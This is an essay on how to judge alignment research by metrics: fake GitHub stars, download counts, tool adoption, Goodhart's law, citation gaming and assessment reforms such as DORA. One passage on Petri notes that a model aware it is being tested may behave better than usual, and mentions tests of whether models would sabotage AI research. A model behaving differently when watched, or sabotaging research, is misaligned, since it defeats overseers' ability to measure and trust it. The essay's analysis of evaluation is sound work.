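The search flagged about 6 million stars on 26,254 repositories as suspected fakes. But fake accounts also star well-known projects to look genuine, so a project can have fake stars without having bought any. To exclude such projects, He and colleagues kept only repositories that had more than 50 suspected fake stars in a single month, where these made up over half of that month's stars and suspected fakes made up over 10% of the repository's total. This left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81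 million stars. The six million in the title includes more than two million stars that the researchers did not link to a campaign.

Fake stars never made up much more than 1% of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated on a few projects. In July 2024, the worst month, about 17% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign.

He and colleagues tested their method on 847 repositories from a known malware operation, and it caught 688 of them (81%). It is harder to tell how many innocent projects it flags, because nobody outside GitHub can prove that a star is fake. As indirect evidence that the method is accurate, they report that 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Many of the deleted projects had names advertising pirated software,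 game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably malware.

This is good evidence about the deleted repositories, but weaker evidence about the 1,783 that survived, the ones an evaluator might come across. He and colleagues point out that even if their method were 99% precise, it would have wrongly flagged about 180 repositories. If all 180 survived, they would make up about a tenth of the surviving repositories. A project with only genuine stars could easily match the low-activity pattern. For example, 60 students on an alignment course might open GitHub accounts, star the course repository as instructed and never log in again.

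In a random sample of 299 surviving repositories that had neither reached GitHub's trending page nor been linked to a published package, 31% were spam or malware and 15% were related to AI or language models. Many of the AI repositories in the wider analysis accompanied academic papers or start-up products. The study names no alignment tool, and a sudden jump in stars does not prove cheating. The method can also miss small purchases. A project that bought 50 stars would fall just below the monthly threshold, even though 50 stars would more than double the count of many research repositories.

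Bought stars seem to attract few real users. Hao He and colleagues found that a 1% increase in a project's fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. These are correlations, and developers who buy stars may also run worse projects.

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) tested whether stars and download counts affect later downloads. They randomly chose 100 of 622 new Python packages and asked people they knew to star them, then bought another 50 stars each for 25 of the 100. Three months later, they detected no effect on downloads. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the median download count of some packages from about 20 to 100, and again detected no effect on later downloads.

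Visible popularity did change behaviour in the song experiment by Salganik and colleagues, but developers have more to lose from a bad choice than listeners do. It may also be that hardly anyone visited the pages of these new packages, so few people saw the extra stars. Shen and Sood caution that their experiments were too small to rule out subtle effects and that larger increases in stars or downloads might have worked. The second experiment does show that anyone who can write a short script can multiply a small package's downloads by five.

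### Three alignment tools

TransformerLens is a library for interpretability research. Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made public in May 2024, is a framework for testing language models. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. It uses one AI model to put another through simulated situations and a third to score the transcripts for misbehaviour.

Dated counts for the two older tools show how much the choice of number matters:

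| | TransformerLens | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in 2024 | 954 (May) | 596 (October) |
| Forks in 2024 | 216 (May) | 108 (October) |
| Stars in 2026 | – | 2,170 (June) |
| Forks in 2026 | – | 550 (June) |
| Downloads in 2026 | 19,775 in a week (April) | 3,685,829 in 30 days (September) |

The 2024 figures for TransformerLens and Inspect come from Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The 2026 star and fork counts come from Good First Issue, a directory of projects that need contributors. The download figures come from two package-tracking pages, DepScope's *transformer_lens* and pepy.tech's *inspect-ai*.

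In 2024 TransformerLens had more stars than Inspect, but in 2026 Inspect had more than 40 times as many weekly downloads. The download counts are from dates five months apart and come from two trackers that may count differently. Inspect probably doesn't have 40 times as many users.

Automation is a more likely explanation. The Inspect figure includes downloads from continuous integration, in which a server runs a project's tests whenever someone changes its code and often reinstalls every package first. A researcher who installs Inspect once and uses it every day for a year adds one download, while a team that makes 30 changes a day and tests each one on four configurations adds 3,600 a month if every test reinstalls Inspect.

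Inspect's own figures also suggest this. The tracker's breakdown by version implies about 24 million downloads over the latest quarter, or 8 million a month, yet the last 30 days had only 3.7 million. A few organisations may have changed the settings on their servers, since it seems unlikely that half of Inspect's users left within weeks.

Download counts can also be too low. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that a computer may reuse a saved copy of a package instead of downloading it again, and that unofficial mirrors of PyPI can make the count too high or too low. This inaccuracy is one reason PyPI does not display download counts.

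Forks are more informative for Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests. Good First Issue's *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_evals* listed 208 forks and 307 stars in December 2025, about two forks for every three stars, compared with about one for every four for Inspect itself. The collection invites outsiders to submit tests, and contributors normally start by forking the repository, so its many forks probably reflect people who wanted to contribute.

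### Who uses them?

Named users are better evidence than any of these counts, because an evaluator can ask them what they use the tool for. AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, built its evaluation platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. AISI chose these examples for an announcement, so they show that serious organisations use Inspect but not how many tried it and stopped using it.

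Anthropic, which made Petri, was its first user and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside the company, AISI made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic then handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, May 2026).

SAELens is one sign that other projects reuse TransformerLens. It is a library for training sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. SourcePulse's *SAELens* describes "deep integration" between the two. But SAELens also works with several alternatives to TransformerLens, so it relies on TransformerLens less than METR's platform relies on Inspect.

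These users are less independent than they look. Petri runs on top of Inspect, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, and installing a package normally downloads its dependencies too, so new Petri users add to Inspect's downloads. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, also founded Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes Petri as a collaboration with AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. AISI is therefore both a user and a developer of Petri. Anyone counting outside adopters should check for such connections, which are common in a small field.

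### What adoption can show that citations cannot

If another team uses a tool for months, the tool must work well enough on that team's computers and problems. Few citing authors or peer reviewers test a tool this way.

Adoption can also show that a tool saved people work. Apollo said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure environments for running AI agents. If ten teams would each have spent three months on such features, sharing them saved up to 30 months of work. The saving is smaller if another framework would soon have offered the same features, or if the teams spent weeks learning to use Inspect.

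Shared code can also improve the research. When AISI introduced Inspect Evals, it observed that organisations had traditionally written their own private versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. With a common version, one person can find and fix a bug for everyone. Until someone does, the bug affects every study that used the code, and several teams may reach the same wrong result.

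Wide use does not prove that a tool measures what its users want to know. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make Petri's results too reassuring. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added ways to make the tests more realistic, and version 3.0 came with an add-on for running them in the software that surrounds a model in real use. Anthropic and AISI were relying on Petri while its developers were still working on this problem. That was reasonable because an imperfect test can find real misbehaviour, but outsiders cannot infer from their use of Petri how much misbehaviour it misses.

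### What adoption misses

A theorem about idealised agents may change how other researchers think about a problem, but it has no repository to star, so anyone comparing GitHub profiles would see no sign of its author's contribution.

Negative results do badly for a different reason. Suppose a team spends six months on a method for detecting deception, finds that it fails and publishes the code. Five other teams read the result and decide not to try the method, which saves each of them months of work. Because nobody then builds on the code, the project gains no dependencies and few downloads.

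These counts miss code that organisations keep private. Before Apollo switched to Inspect, its private framework would have had no public stars, even though Apollo ran its evaluations on it. AISI says that much of the infrastructure behind serious evaluations is rarely documented and that every team builds it from scratch. An engineer who has spent three years on such systems may have far fewer GitHub stars than a colleague who wrote a popular tutorial.

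Adoption also doesn't show whether the research done with a tool was worth doing. TransformerLens could save a thousand researchers a week each, but that would matter little if most of their experiments taught nobody anything about making AI systems safer. Its download count would be the same either way. To judge the value of the research, an evaluator has to pick a few studies that relied on the tool and assess their findings.

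## What happens when the numbers become targets?

Developers buy GitHub stars because other people judge projects by them. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now quote a simpler version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Campbell's law, a broader claim by the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. If funders reward citations, Goodhart's law predicts that citations will become a worse guide to good papers, and Campbell's law predicts that the papers will also get worse.

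### Four ways for a metric to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that people often run together.

Regressional Goodhart happens because every imperfect metric is partly noise, so picking the highest scores also selects for favourable noise. The most cited paper of the year is probably good, but it probably also had a fashionable topic, a famous author or good timing.

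Extremal Goodhart happens when extreme scores arise in a different way from ordinary ones. For example, most researchers with a high h-index earned it with their own papers, but some physicists got theirs by belonging to a giant collaboration.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone tries to improve quality by changing something that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2018) reports that papers with longer titles, longer abstracts and more references get more citations. A supervisor who told students to write longer abstracts would not improve their research. The supervisor might sincerely believe the advice, so this failure doesn't require dishonesty.

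Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. A researcher who learns that a hiring committee counts citations might add unnecessary references to their own earlier work. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Paying researchers per publication has a similar result if they split one study into several papers.

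*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional case doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The objection is historically fair, since he wrote about pressure and control, and noise can arise without either. But the distinction is useful to an evaluator, because keeping a metric secret would prevent people from gaming it but wouldn't reduce the noise.

### How much quality does a high score buy?

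The regressional case is easy to calculate. Suppose that a metric and quality are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A paper with a metric score of $m$ then has an expected quality of

$$E(Q \mid M=m) = r\,m$$

The top 1% of papers by the metric score on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the metric correlates with quality at 0.3, their expected quality is only $0.3 \times 2.67 = 0.8$ standard deviations above average. A paper at that level is better than about 79% of papers. About a fifth of the selected papers would be below average in quality, and only about 6% would be in the top 1% by quality.

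| Papers selected by the metric | Average metric score | Expected quality if r = 0.3 | Expected quality if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.01 | 1.68 |

Selecting papers more strictly by a metric brings smaller and smaller gains in quality. A funder who moves from the top 10% to the top 0.1% rejects 99 of every 100 papers that passed the first cutoff. If the metric's correlation with quality is 0.3, this raises the average quality of the selected papers by only about half a standard deviation.

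*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Here the funder can make the correction by multiplying each score by $r$. If $r$ is the same for everyone, the ranking doesn't change, so the funder picks the same papers but expects less of them. The correction can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one researcher scores 2.5 based on two papers, with $r = 0.3$, and another scores 1.5 based on twenty, with $r = 0.7$. Their expected qualities are 0.75 and 1.05, so the second researcher is the better choice despite the lower score.

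This assumes joint normality, which is more plausible for the logarithms of citation counts than for the raw counts. Even for the logarithms, the assumption may fail at the extremes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends critically on how common very large gaps are between the metric and the goal. If they are common enough, selecting harder on the metric can become useless (the weak form of the law) or even harmful (the strong form). The UK's research assessment gives no sign of the strong form for citations, since Thelwall and colleagues found that average expert grades kept rising with the logarithm of the citation count.

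### Have researchers changed how they publish?

Fire and Guestrin looked for evidence of Goodhart's law in a database of more than 120 million papers. Over the decades, papers became shorter, their author and reference lists grew, and self-citations increased. Researchers who started in the 1950s had a few co-authors over 25 years, but those who started in the 1990s averaged more than 60 over a similar period. In the journal *Cell*, about 80% of papers in 2016 had an author who had published there before, up from less than 40% in 1980. Fire and Guestrin conclude that paper counts, citations and the h-index have become targets.

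The trends are real, but they don't show why people changed their behaviour. Fire and Guestrin had no comparison group of researchers whose careers didn't depend on metrics. Research may need larger teams than it used to, and online search has made it easier to find papers to cite. Some trends also follow from others. A longer author list is more likely to include someone who has published in *Cell* before, and a longer reference list has room for more self-citations even if authors are no keener to cite themselves.

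In Italy, a 2010 reform required anyone seeking a post as an associate or full professor to obtain a national qualification. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) explains that candidates in the sciences had to pass thresholds on two of three numbers: journal articles, citations and the h-index. The thresholds were initially the medians for people who already held the post. Self-citations counted, so candidates could raise their citations and h-index by citing themselves.

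Baccini and colleagues also looked for signs of citation clubs, whose members agree to cite each other. A club is hard to spot in one member's record, so they looked at Italy as a whole. Their "inwardness" indicator is the percentage of citations to a country's papers that come from papers with an author in the same country. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% in 2000 to 30.7% in 2016. It rose by 8.3 percentage points from 2008 to 2016 alone, compared with an average of 3.6 in the ten other rich countries they examined. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

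More international collaboration would also raise inwardness, but Italy's collaboration did not grow unusually. Italian researchers could instead have moved to narrower topics that mostly interested other Italians. Baccini and colleagues have no direct evidence against this, but they doubt that it would happen in nearly every field, and only in Italy, just as the rules changed. They conclude that gaming is the most likely explanation.

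Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, tested how the same reform affected individuals. They followed more than 15,000 Italian professors and controlled for factors such as how many of their own papers each could have cited. Self-citation rates rose in every discipline and at every rank, by 9.5% on average, and the size of the increase depended on a professor's position in the accreditation system. Very few individuals were extreme cases. Abramo and colleagues warn that the increase isn't necessarily gaming, because authors who know that citations count may become more careful to credit their own relevant work.

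A rough calculation suggests that self-citation explains only part of the national trend. Abramo and colleagues mention a Norwegian study in which 21% of citations came from papers that shared an author with the cited paper. If Italy's share was similar, a 9.5% increase in self-citations would add about 2 percentage points to its inwardness. Italy's inwardness rose 4.7 points more than the average for the other countries, so the rest would have to come from citation clubs or more innocent causes.

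The dispute isn't settled. *The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) rejects the finding and credits the evaluations with raising the impact of Italian research. But it relies on data about the world's top 100,000 scientists, who probably include few people struggling to pass a threshold. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023) examined 50 countries and found that country self-citation had fallen in most of them, but 12, including Italy, had anomalous trends. Together, the studies make it likely that many Italian researchers responded to the rules, but they don't show which citations were illegitimate.

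### Citations for sale

Some cases of manipulation are much clearer. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu et al., 2024) compared five suspicious Google Scholar profiles with those of similar researchers. The suspicious authors' citations jumped in one year, and 96% of that year's citations were missing from Scopus, compared with 43% for the similar researchers. Ten papers each cited the same 45 works by one of the suspicious authors. Of the 50 citing papers that the team checked, 18 listed the suspicious author's works in the bibliography but never cited any of them in the text.

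The team then used a language model to write 20 papers by a fictional author, created a Google Scholar profile for this person and bought 50 citations from a company that had supplied one of the five. The purchase shows that citations are for sale, but not how many researchers buy them. More than a decade earlier, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) had already got false papers into Google Scholar and used them to inflate researchers' citation records, as they describe in *The Google Scholar Experiment*.

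People who buy citations have a reason to choose Google Scholar. When Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed academics at the world's ten highest-ranked universities, most said they considered citations when evaluating candidates, and over 60% of those got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. It is also the natural choice for counting citations to alignment research because it includes preprints, which Scopus mostly leaves out.

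### What language models make cheaper

The number of machine-learning papers was growing quickly before language models could help write them. Su and colleagues report that NeurIPS received 3,240 submissions in 2017, 12,345 in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025, which is growth of about 25% a year up to 2023 and 32% a year afterwards. ICML submissions grew at a similar rate, from 1,676 in 2017 to 12,107 in 2025. Language models may have contributed to the recent acceleration, but more people and money entering the field would be enough to explain most of the growth.

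A rise in submissions makes the metrics worse measures of quality, whatever caused the rise. Su and colleagues note that conferences now rely on graduate and even undergraduate students as reviewers, and that more reviewers use language models. Each new paper also cites earlier ones, so citation counts rise even if nobody's work has become more useful.

Fabricated references are better evidence of careless machine writing, because a careful author has no reason to cite a paper that doesn't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references have always failed to match any known work because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the team measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its earlier level. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in peer-reviewed papers from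 PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint site for the social sciences. The team estimates almost 147,000 fabricated references for 2025 across the four collections it studied, assuming the trend up to August continued.

The estimate covers only invented titles, so it misses real titles with the wrong authors. In most of the affected papers, only a small proportion of the references were fabricated, which suggests that many authors accept some of a language model's suggestions without checking them. Reviewers rarely catch these errors. Among biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the unmatched references remained in the published version.

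Smaller studies show the same rise nearer to alignment research. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. For *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, researchers checked suspicious references by hand. They confirmed 3 fabrications at the field's SIGCSE conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Their check was deliberately strict and confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates across all venues, so an evaluator shouldn't treat an automated flag as proof.

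Language models may distort citation counts more through the real references they suggest than through the ones they fabricate, since a reference to a nonexistent paper adds nothing to a real paper's count. Zhao and colleagues found that when a fabricated reference named real people, they tended to be prominent, with 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references. The valid references in the same papers also leaned towards well-known authors, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If language models mostly recommend famous researchers, they will strengthen the cumulative advantage that highly cited researchers already have.

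Paper counts are becoming less informative too. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, but by 2025 the gap in output had largely closed. Zhao and colleagues think language models helped close it. Some of the narrowing would have happened anyway, because people with few papers are often early in their careers and about to publish more.

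### Machine-written posts on LessWrong

Forum posts have even less protection than papers, since no one has to review a new post. LessWrong rejects some posts as machine-written, mostly through an automated detector. Its moderators also planned to require labels on text from language models, and one confirmed in a debate about the plan that the label would apply even if a human expert had guided the model throughout.

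A critic replied that this would group careful work with junk. Someone who spent weeks guiding an AI system through a good alignment project would then have to persuade people to read the research despite the label. The critic wanted the forum to filter by content instead, and calculated that moderators had manually rejected only about a dozen posts for machine writing in six months, while the forum accepted about 500 posts in a single month.

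The moderator pointed to the public list of rejected posts and asked whether anyone thought the site would be better if such posts were let in unmarked. The moderator also doubted that language models could yet do useful alignment research cheaply enough to make human checking unnecessary. An expert could verify a good result and write it up, or use their reputation to attract readers. This is a reasonable way to protect readers' time, but it makes reputation more important and so favours authors who are already known. The doubt about capability may also soon be out of date, since AI agents can already find and test fixes for well-characterised alignment failures.

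Karma is still useful if voters read posts before voting. But a fluent post is no longer good evidence that its author spent time on the problem, and a voter who skims is less likely to notice that an argument is empty.

### Has this happened in alignment research?

Nobody seems to have shown that alignment researchers changed topics because of a metric, though people sometimes allege that metrics push them towards quick benchmark papers and away from slow theory. Conference papers on interpretability far outnumber those on agent foundations. Metrics could explain that, but so could theorists publishing elsewhere, or most researchers thinking that experiments are more useful. Baccini and colleagues list the avoidance of risky and unconventional topics among the known effects of metrics on science, but say that evidence for such effects was mostly anecdotal until recently.

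Another allegation is that researchers write to win approval on the forums. One regular LessWrong author described spending about a month of full-time work on two posts, which got 71 and 36 karma. Three posts that each took a few hours got 57, 60 and 121. The author thought the longer projects were full of technical detail and less fun to read. The author also thought that a catchy title, a current controversy and a conclusion readers already liked would raise a post's karma.

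Five posts by one person are weak evidence, but they fit the forum's voting patterns, which favour accessible topics. The posts also show that an incentive doesn't always change behaviour. The author recommended ignoring karma and kept doing the long projects because they advanced a research agenda. Another user replied that karma affects how many people read a post, which authors have good reason to care about.

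Better evidence would require a before-and-after comparison like the Italian one. If a large alignment funder announced that it would count citations or karma, someone could check whether its applicants changed topics more than other researchers did.

### Which countermeasures work?

Using several measures is a common remedy, and the Leiden Manifesto, a statement on responsible metrics, recommends it. It helps only if the measures have different weaknesses. Suppose two metrics each correlate with quality at $r$ and with each other at $\rho$. The average of the two then correlates with quality at

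$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

If $r$ is 0.3 and the metrics are strongly correlated with each other ($\rho = 0.8$), their average has a correlation of only 0.32 with quality. If they are nearly independent ($\rho = 0.1$), that correlation is 0.40, and the expected quality of the top 1% rises from 0.84 to 1.08 standard deviations above the mean.

The Italian rules used three indicators, but two were calculated from the same citations. Baccini and colleagues take the result as evidence that using several indicators doesn't prevent gaming. It is stronger evidence against using indicators that researchers can raise together with one trick. An alignment funder would do better to combine citations from other groups with a call to a team that uses the applicant's code, because buying citations wouldn't help the applicant in that call.

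Scoring work later removes some of the reward for hype. Brief popularity has time to fade, and other teams have time to find errors. LessWrong's Annual Review uses a delay for this reason. But a bought citation still counts years later unless somebody removes it. Italy counted citations over 10 or 15 years, and researchers still had a reason to add more. Delays also hurt early-career researchers, who need jobs before their work is scored.

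Audits can find crude manipulation. In *Quantitative research assessment*, Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023) discuss using metrics to detect gaming, which they divide into types based on authorship, citations, editors and journals, as well as fabrication. Ibrahim and colleagues propose one such metric, the $c^2$-index, which is the largest number $n$ such that $n$ papers each cite a researcher at least $n$ times. They then multiply it by the share of the researcher's citations that come from those papers. For a researcher with an index of 40, if those 40 citing papers account for 10% of all their citations, the adjusted score is 4.

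No Nobel laureate in Ibrahim and colleagues' data scored above 2, while all four scientists they checked from public scandals scored above 5. In a database of over 200 million papers, 485 researchers scored at least 5. The measure is a good way to choose whose record to examine, but Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove misconduct. A pioneer in a small field, such as agent foundations, might also collect dozens of citations per paper.

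Other warning signs are less reliable in alignment. A large gap between Google Scholar and Scopus looked suspicious in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, but an honest alignment researcher whose readers mostly write preprints would also have one. Self-citation rates can mislead as well. A published ranking gave one Italian researcher a self-citation rate of 92% because it counted every citation from any of her co-authors as a self-citation. When Abramo and colleagues checked by hand, her own rate was below 25%, and most of the rest came from one prolific colleague.

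Reading the citing papers is slower but more informative. An evaluator can open ten papers that cite an applicant's best-known work and see whether each one uses its results, mentions it in passing or only lists it in the bibliography. The evaluator can also check whether the references in the applicant's own papers exist and support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues think real papers cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented titles and harder to detect.

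## What do DORA, the Leiden Manifesto and similar statements require, and have they changed practice?

Several groups have published rules for using metrics to support expert judgement, an approach called responsible metrics. The best-known set is the *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*, or DORA, which journal editors and publishers began drafting at a cell biology meeting in December 2012. DORA is also the name of the organisation that now promotes it.

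### DORA and the journal impact factor

DORA's main target is the journal impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a year. The impact factor began as a tool to help librarians choose journals, but committees later used it to judge the people who published in them.

DORA lists four problems with the journal impact factor: a few papers receive most of a journal's citations, citation rates differ between fields and article types, editors can manipulate the number, and the data behind it aren't public. The first problem matters most to someone judging a single paper, because a few highly cited papers can raise a journal's average well above what most of its papers receive.

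Impact factors also seem to be a poor guide to rigour. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies that compared impact factors with features such as sample size and reproducibility, and found little or no evidence that impact factors measure research quality. In social and personality psychology, the journals with the highest impact factors tended to publish studies with smaller samples. Yang defends impact factors in *Promotion and tenure for medical physicists should be based on article specific measures*, citing a survey in which American physicians rated nine medical journals. But even if impact factors track the reputation of journals, a single paper can be much better or worse than its journal's average.

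DORA's central recommendation is not to use journal-based metrics as a substitute for judging individual articles, to assess a scientist's contributions, or in hiring, promotion and funding decisions. Its other 17 recommendations include these:

- Funders and institutions should state their criteria and make clear, especially to early-career applicants, that a paper's content matters much more than its metrics or where it appeared.
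- They should also consider datasets, software and influence on policy or practice.
- Researchers who sit on committees should judge content. In their own applications, they can use a range of article-level metrics as evidence of impact.

Few alignment researchers depend on impact factors, because much of their work appears at conferences, as preprints or on forums. But an employer who treats acceptance at NeurIPS as proof that a paper is good makes the same mistake of judging a paper by where it appeared. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

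### The ten Leiden principles

Hicks, Wouters and colleagues (2015), in *The Leiden Manifesto*, set out ten principles for research metrics of every kind. One of them is Ludo Waltman, who had earlier shown that the h-index ranks researchers inconsistently. They wanted evaluators to use metrics more carefully, not to give them up. Their principles are easier to apply when grouped by the stage of an evaluation:

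| Stage | Principles, with their original numbers |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Match the indicators to the mission of the researcher or group (2). Protect excellent research on local subjects (3). Allow for differences between fields (6). |
| Collecting the data | Keep the process open, transparent and simple (4). Let the people under evaluation check the data (5). |
| Reaching a judgement | Use numbers to support expert assessment (1). Judge individuals on their whole portfolio (7). Avoid false precision (8). |
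| Afterwards | Watch how the indicators change people's behaviour (9). Review and update them (10). |

Hicks and colleagues describe a group of European historians who got a low rating because they wrote books instead of articles in indexed journals. The historians belonged to a psychology department, so the evaluators judged them by psychology's publishing habits. An alignment theorist in a large machine-learning department could have the same problem.

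In the 1990s, Australia funded universities largely by the number of papers they published. By 2000, a paper in a refereed journal was worth about 800 Australian dollars to a university. Researchers published more, but the extra papers appeared in less-cited journals.

Hicks and colleagues prefer percentiles to averages for comparisons across fields. An evaluator records whether each paper is in the top 1%, 10% or 20% of its field by citations, so one very highly cited paper can't lift a whole group to the top of a ranking. Someone still has to define the field, which is difficult for alignment.

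The Leiden Manifesto's principles can also conflict. A simple indicator is easy to check but may ignore differences between fields, and correcting for those differences makes the indicator harder for the people it affects to understand. The manifesto tells evaluators to strike a balance but doesn't say how.

### From principles to commitments

*The Metric Tide*, the 2015 report of a British review chaired by James Wilsdon, covers much of the same ground under five headings:

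- Robustness means using the most accurate and complete data available.
- Humility means letting numbers support expert assessment without replacing it.
- Transparency means that the people under evaluation can test the results.
- Diversity means using a range of indicators that suit different fields and careers.
- Reflexivity means anticipating the effects of indicators and updating them in response.

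The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) asks organisations to promise more. Its *Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment* (2022) contains ten commitments. The four core ones are to recognise many kinds of research contribution, rely mainly on qualitative judgement with peer review at its centre, abandon inappropriate uses of journal- and publication-based metrics, and keep university rankings out of research assessment.

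"Inappropriate" uses include relying exclusively on counts of papers, citations or grants, judging work by metrics tied to its venue, format or language, and relying on any other metric that doesn't properly capture quality or impact. The last category is vague, because people who use a metric usually believe it does capture them.

Signatories have a year to share an action plan and five years to complete at least one cycle of reviewing and developing their criteria. But the agreement isn't legally binding, and progress reports are mainly self-assessments.

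DORA later went beyond journal metrics. DORA (2024) announced new advice that avoids simple rules about which indicators to use, and instead asks evaluators to be clear, transparent, specific, contextual and fair. The advice itself, *Guidance on the responsible use of quantitative indicators in research assessment* (2024), covers four more kinds of number:

- **Citation counts** may partly reflect where a paper appeared. When several journals published the same editorial, citations to the copies correlated with the journals' impact factors, although the text was identical.
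- **The h-index** needs a justification. An organisation that uses it should be able to explain what it shows about an individual and how it allows for age, field and career breaks.
- **Field-normalised averages** are reliable only for large collections, typically thousands of papers. This rules them out for nearly every alignment group.
- **Altmetrics**, which count attention in places such as social media, news and policy documents, don't measure quality. The individual mentions behind a score can still be useful evidence of who took an interest.

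The statements differ most in what they ask people to promise:

| Statement | Main concern | What it commits organisations to |
|---|---|---|
| DORA (2012) | Journal impact factors | Signatories support its recommendations, with no deadline |
| Leiden Manifesto (2015) | Careless use of any indicator | Nothing, because it is advice |
| *The Metric Tide* (2015) | Metrics in UK research | Nothing, because it is a set of recommendations |
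| CoARA agreement (2022) | The whole assessment process | Signatories share an action plan and review their criteria |
| DORA guidance (2024) | Citations, the h-index and altmetrics | Nothing, because it is advice |

### Have they changed practice?

According to DORA, more than 25,000 individuals and organisations have signed its declaration, but an individual's signature doesn't bind their employer. University Affairs' *The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment continues to gain traction* reports that only seven of the 981 Canadian signatories were universities or colleges.

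Some organisations that signed DORA also reviewed or revised their own practices. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory signed in 2018 and set up a working group to examine its practices, according to *Evolving DORA* (ASCB). The University of Cambridge was updating its recruitment and reward schemes when it signed in 2019, according to *Cambridge signs up to research assessment declaration* (Research Professional News, 2019). These steps are promising, but they don't show that any committee selected different people as a result.

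McKiernan and colleagues collected 864 documents about staff promotion from 129 American and Canadian universities and searched them for "impact factor" and closely related terms such as "high-impact journal".

| | All universities | Research-intensive | Master's-level | Undergraduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities in the study | 129 | 57 | 39 | 33 |
| Mentioned impact factors | 23% | 40% | 18% | 0% |

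Of the 30 universities that mentioned journal impact factors, 87% had at least one document supporting their use and 13% had at least one urging caution. None prohibited them. One institute at Loyola University Chicago multiplied each paper's citations by its journal's impact factor, so a paper with 50 citations would score 500 in a journal with an impact factor of 10 but 100 in one with an impact factor of 2.

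None of the 129 universities had signed DORA, so the study doesn't show whether signing makes a difference. It also covers only written rules, and committees may ignore those rules or check impact factors when a document mentions only "top-tier" journals.

*Mind the Gap* (Di Donato, Mannocci and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a signatory changed its practice. Italy's National Research Council (CNR) signed the CoARA agreement in November 2022 and wrote the core commitments into its 2023 calls for promotion. The study examined all 4,090 criteria that CNR's 90 evaluation committees then set. Most committees didn't fully recognise the diversity of research contributions, and many undervalued or excluded work such as teaching and public engagement. Committees still widely used mechanical metrics, and often used journal-based indicators to assess quality.

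The study counted a committee as fully compliant with the first commitment only if it let every type of product and qualification earn the maximum score, which is more than the agreement's text clearly requires. The calls also came out less than a year after CNR signed. Because the study covers a single round of promotions, it can't show whether the committees relied on metrics less than before. It does show that signing an agreement, and even quoting it in the official rules, isn't enough to ensure compliance if committees can set their own criteria.

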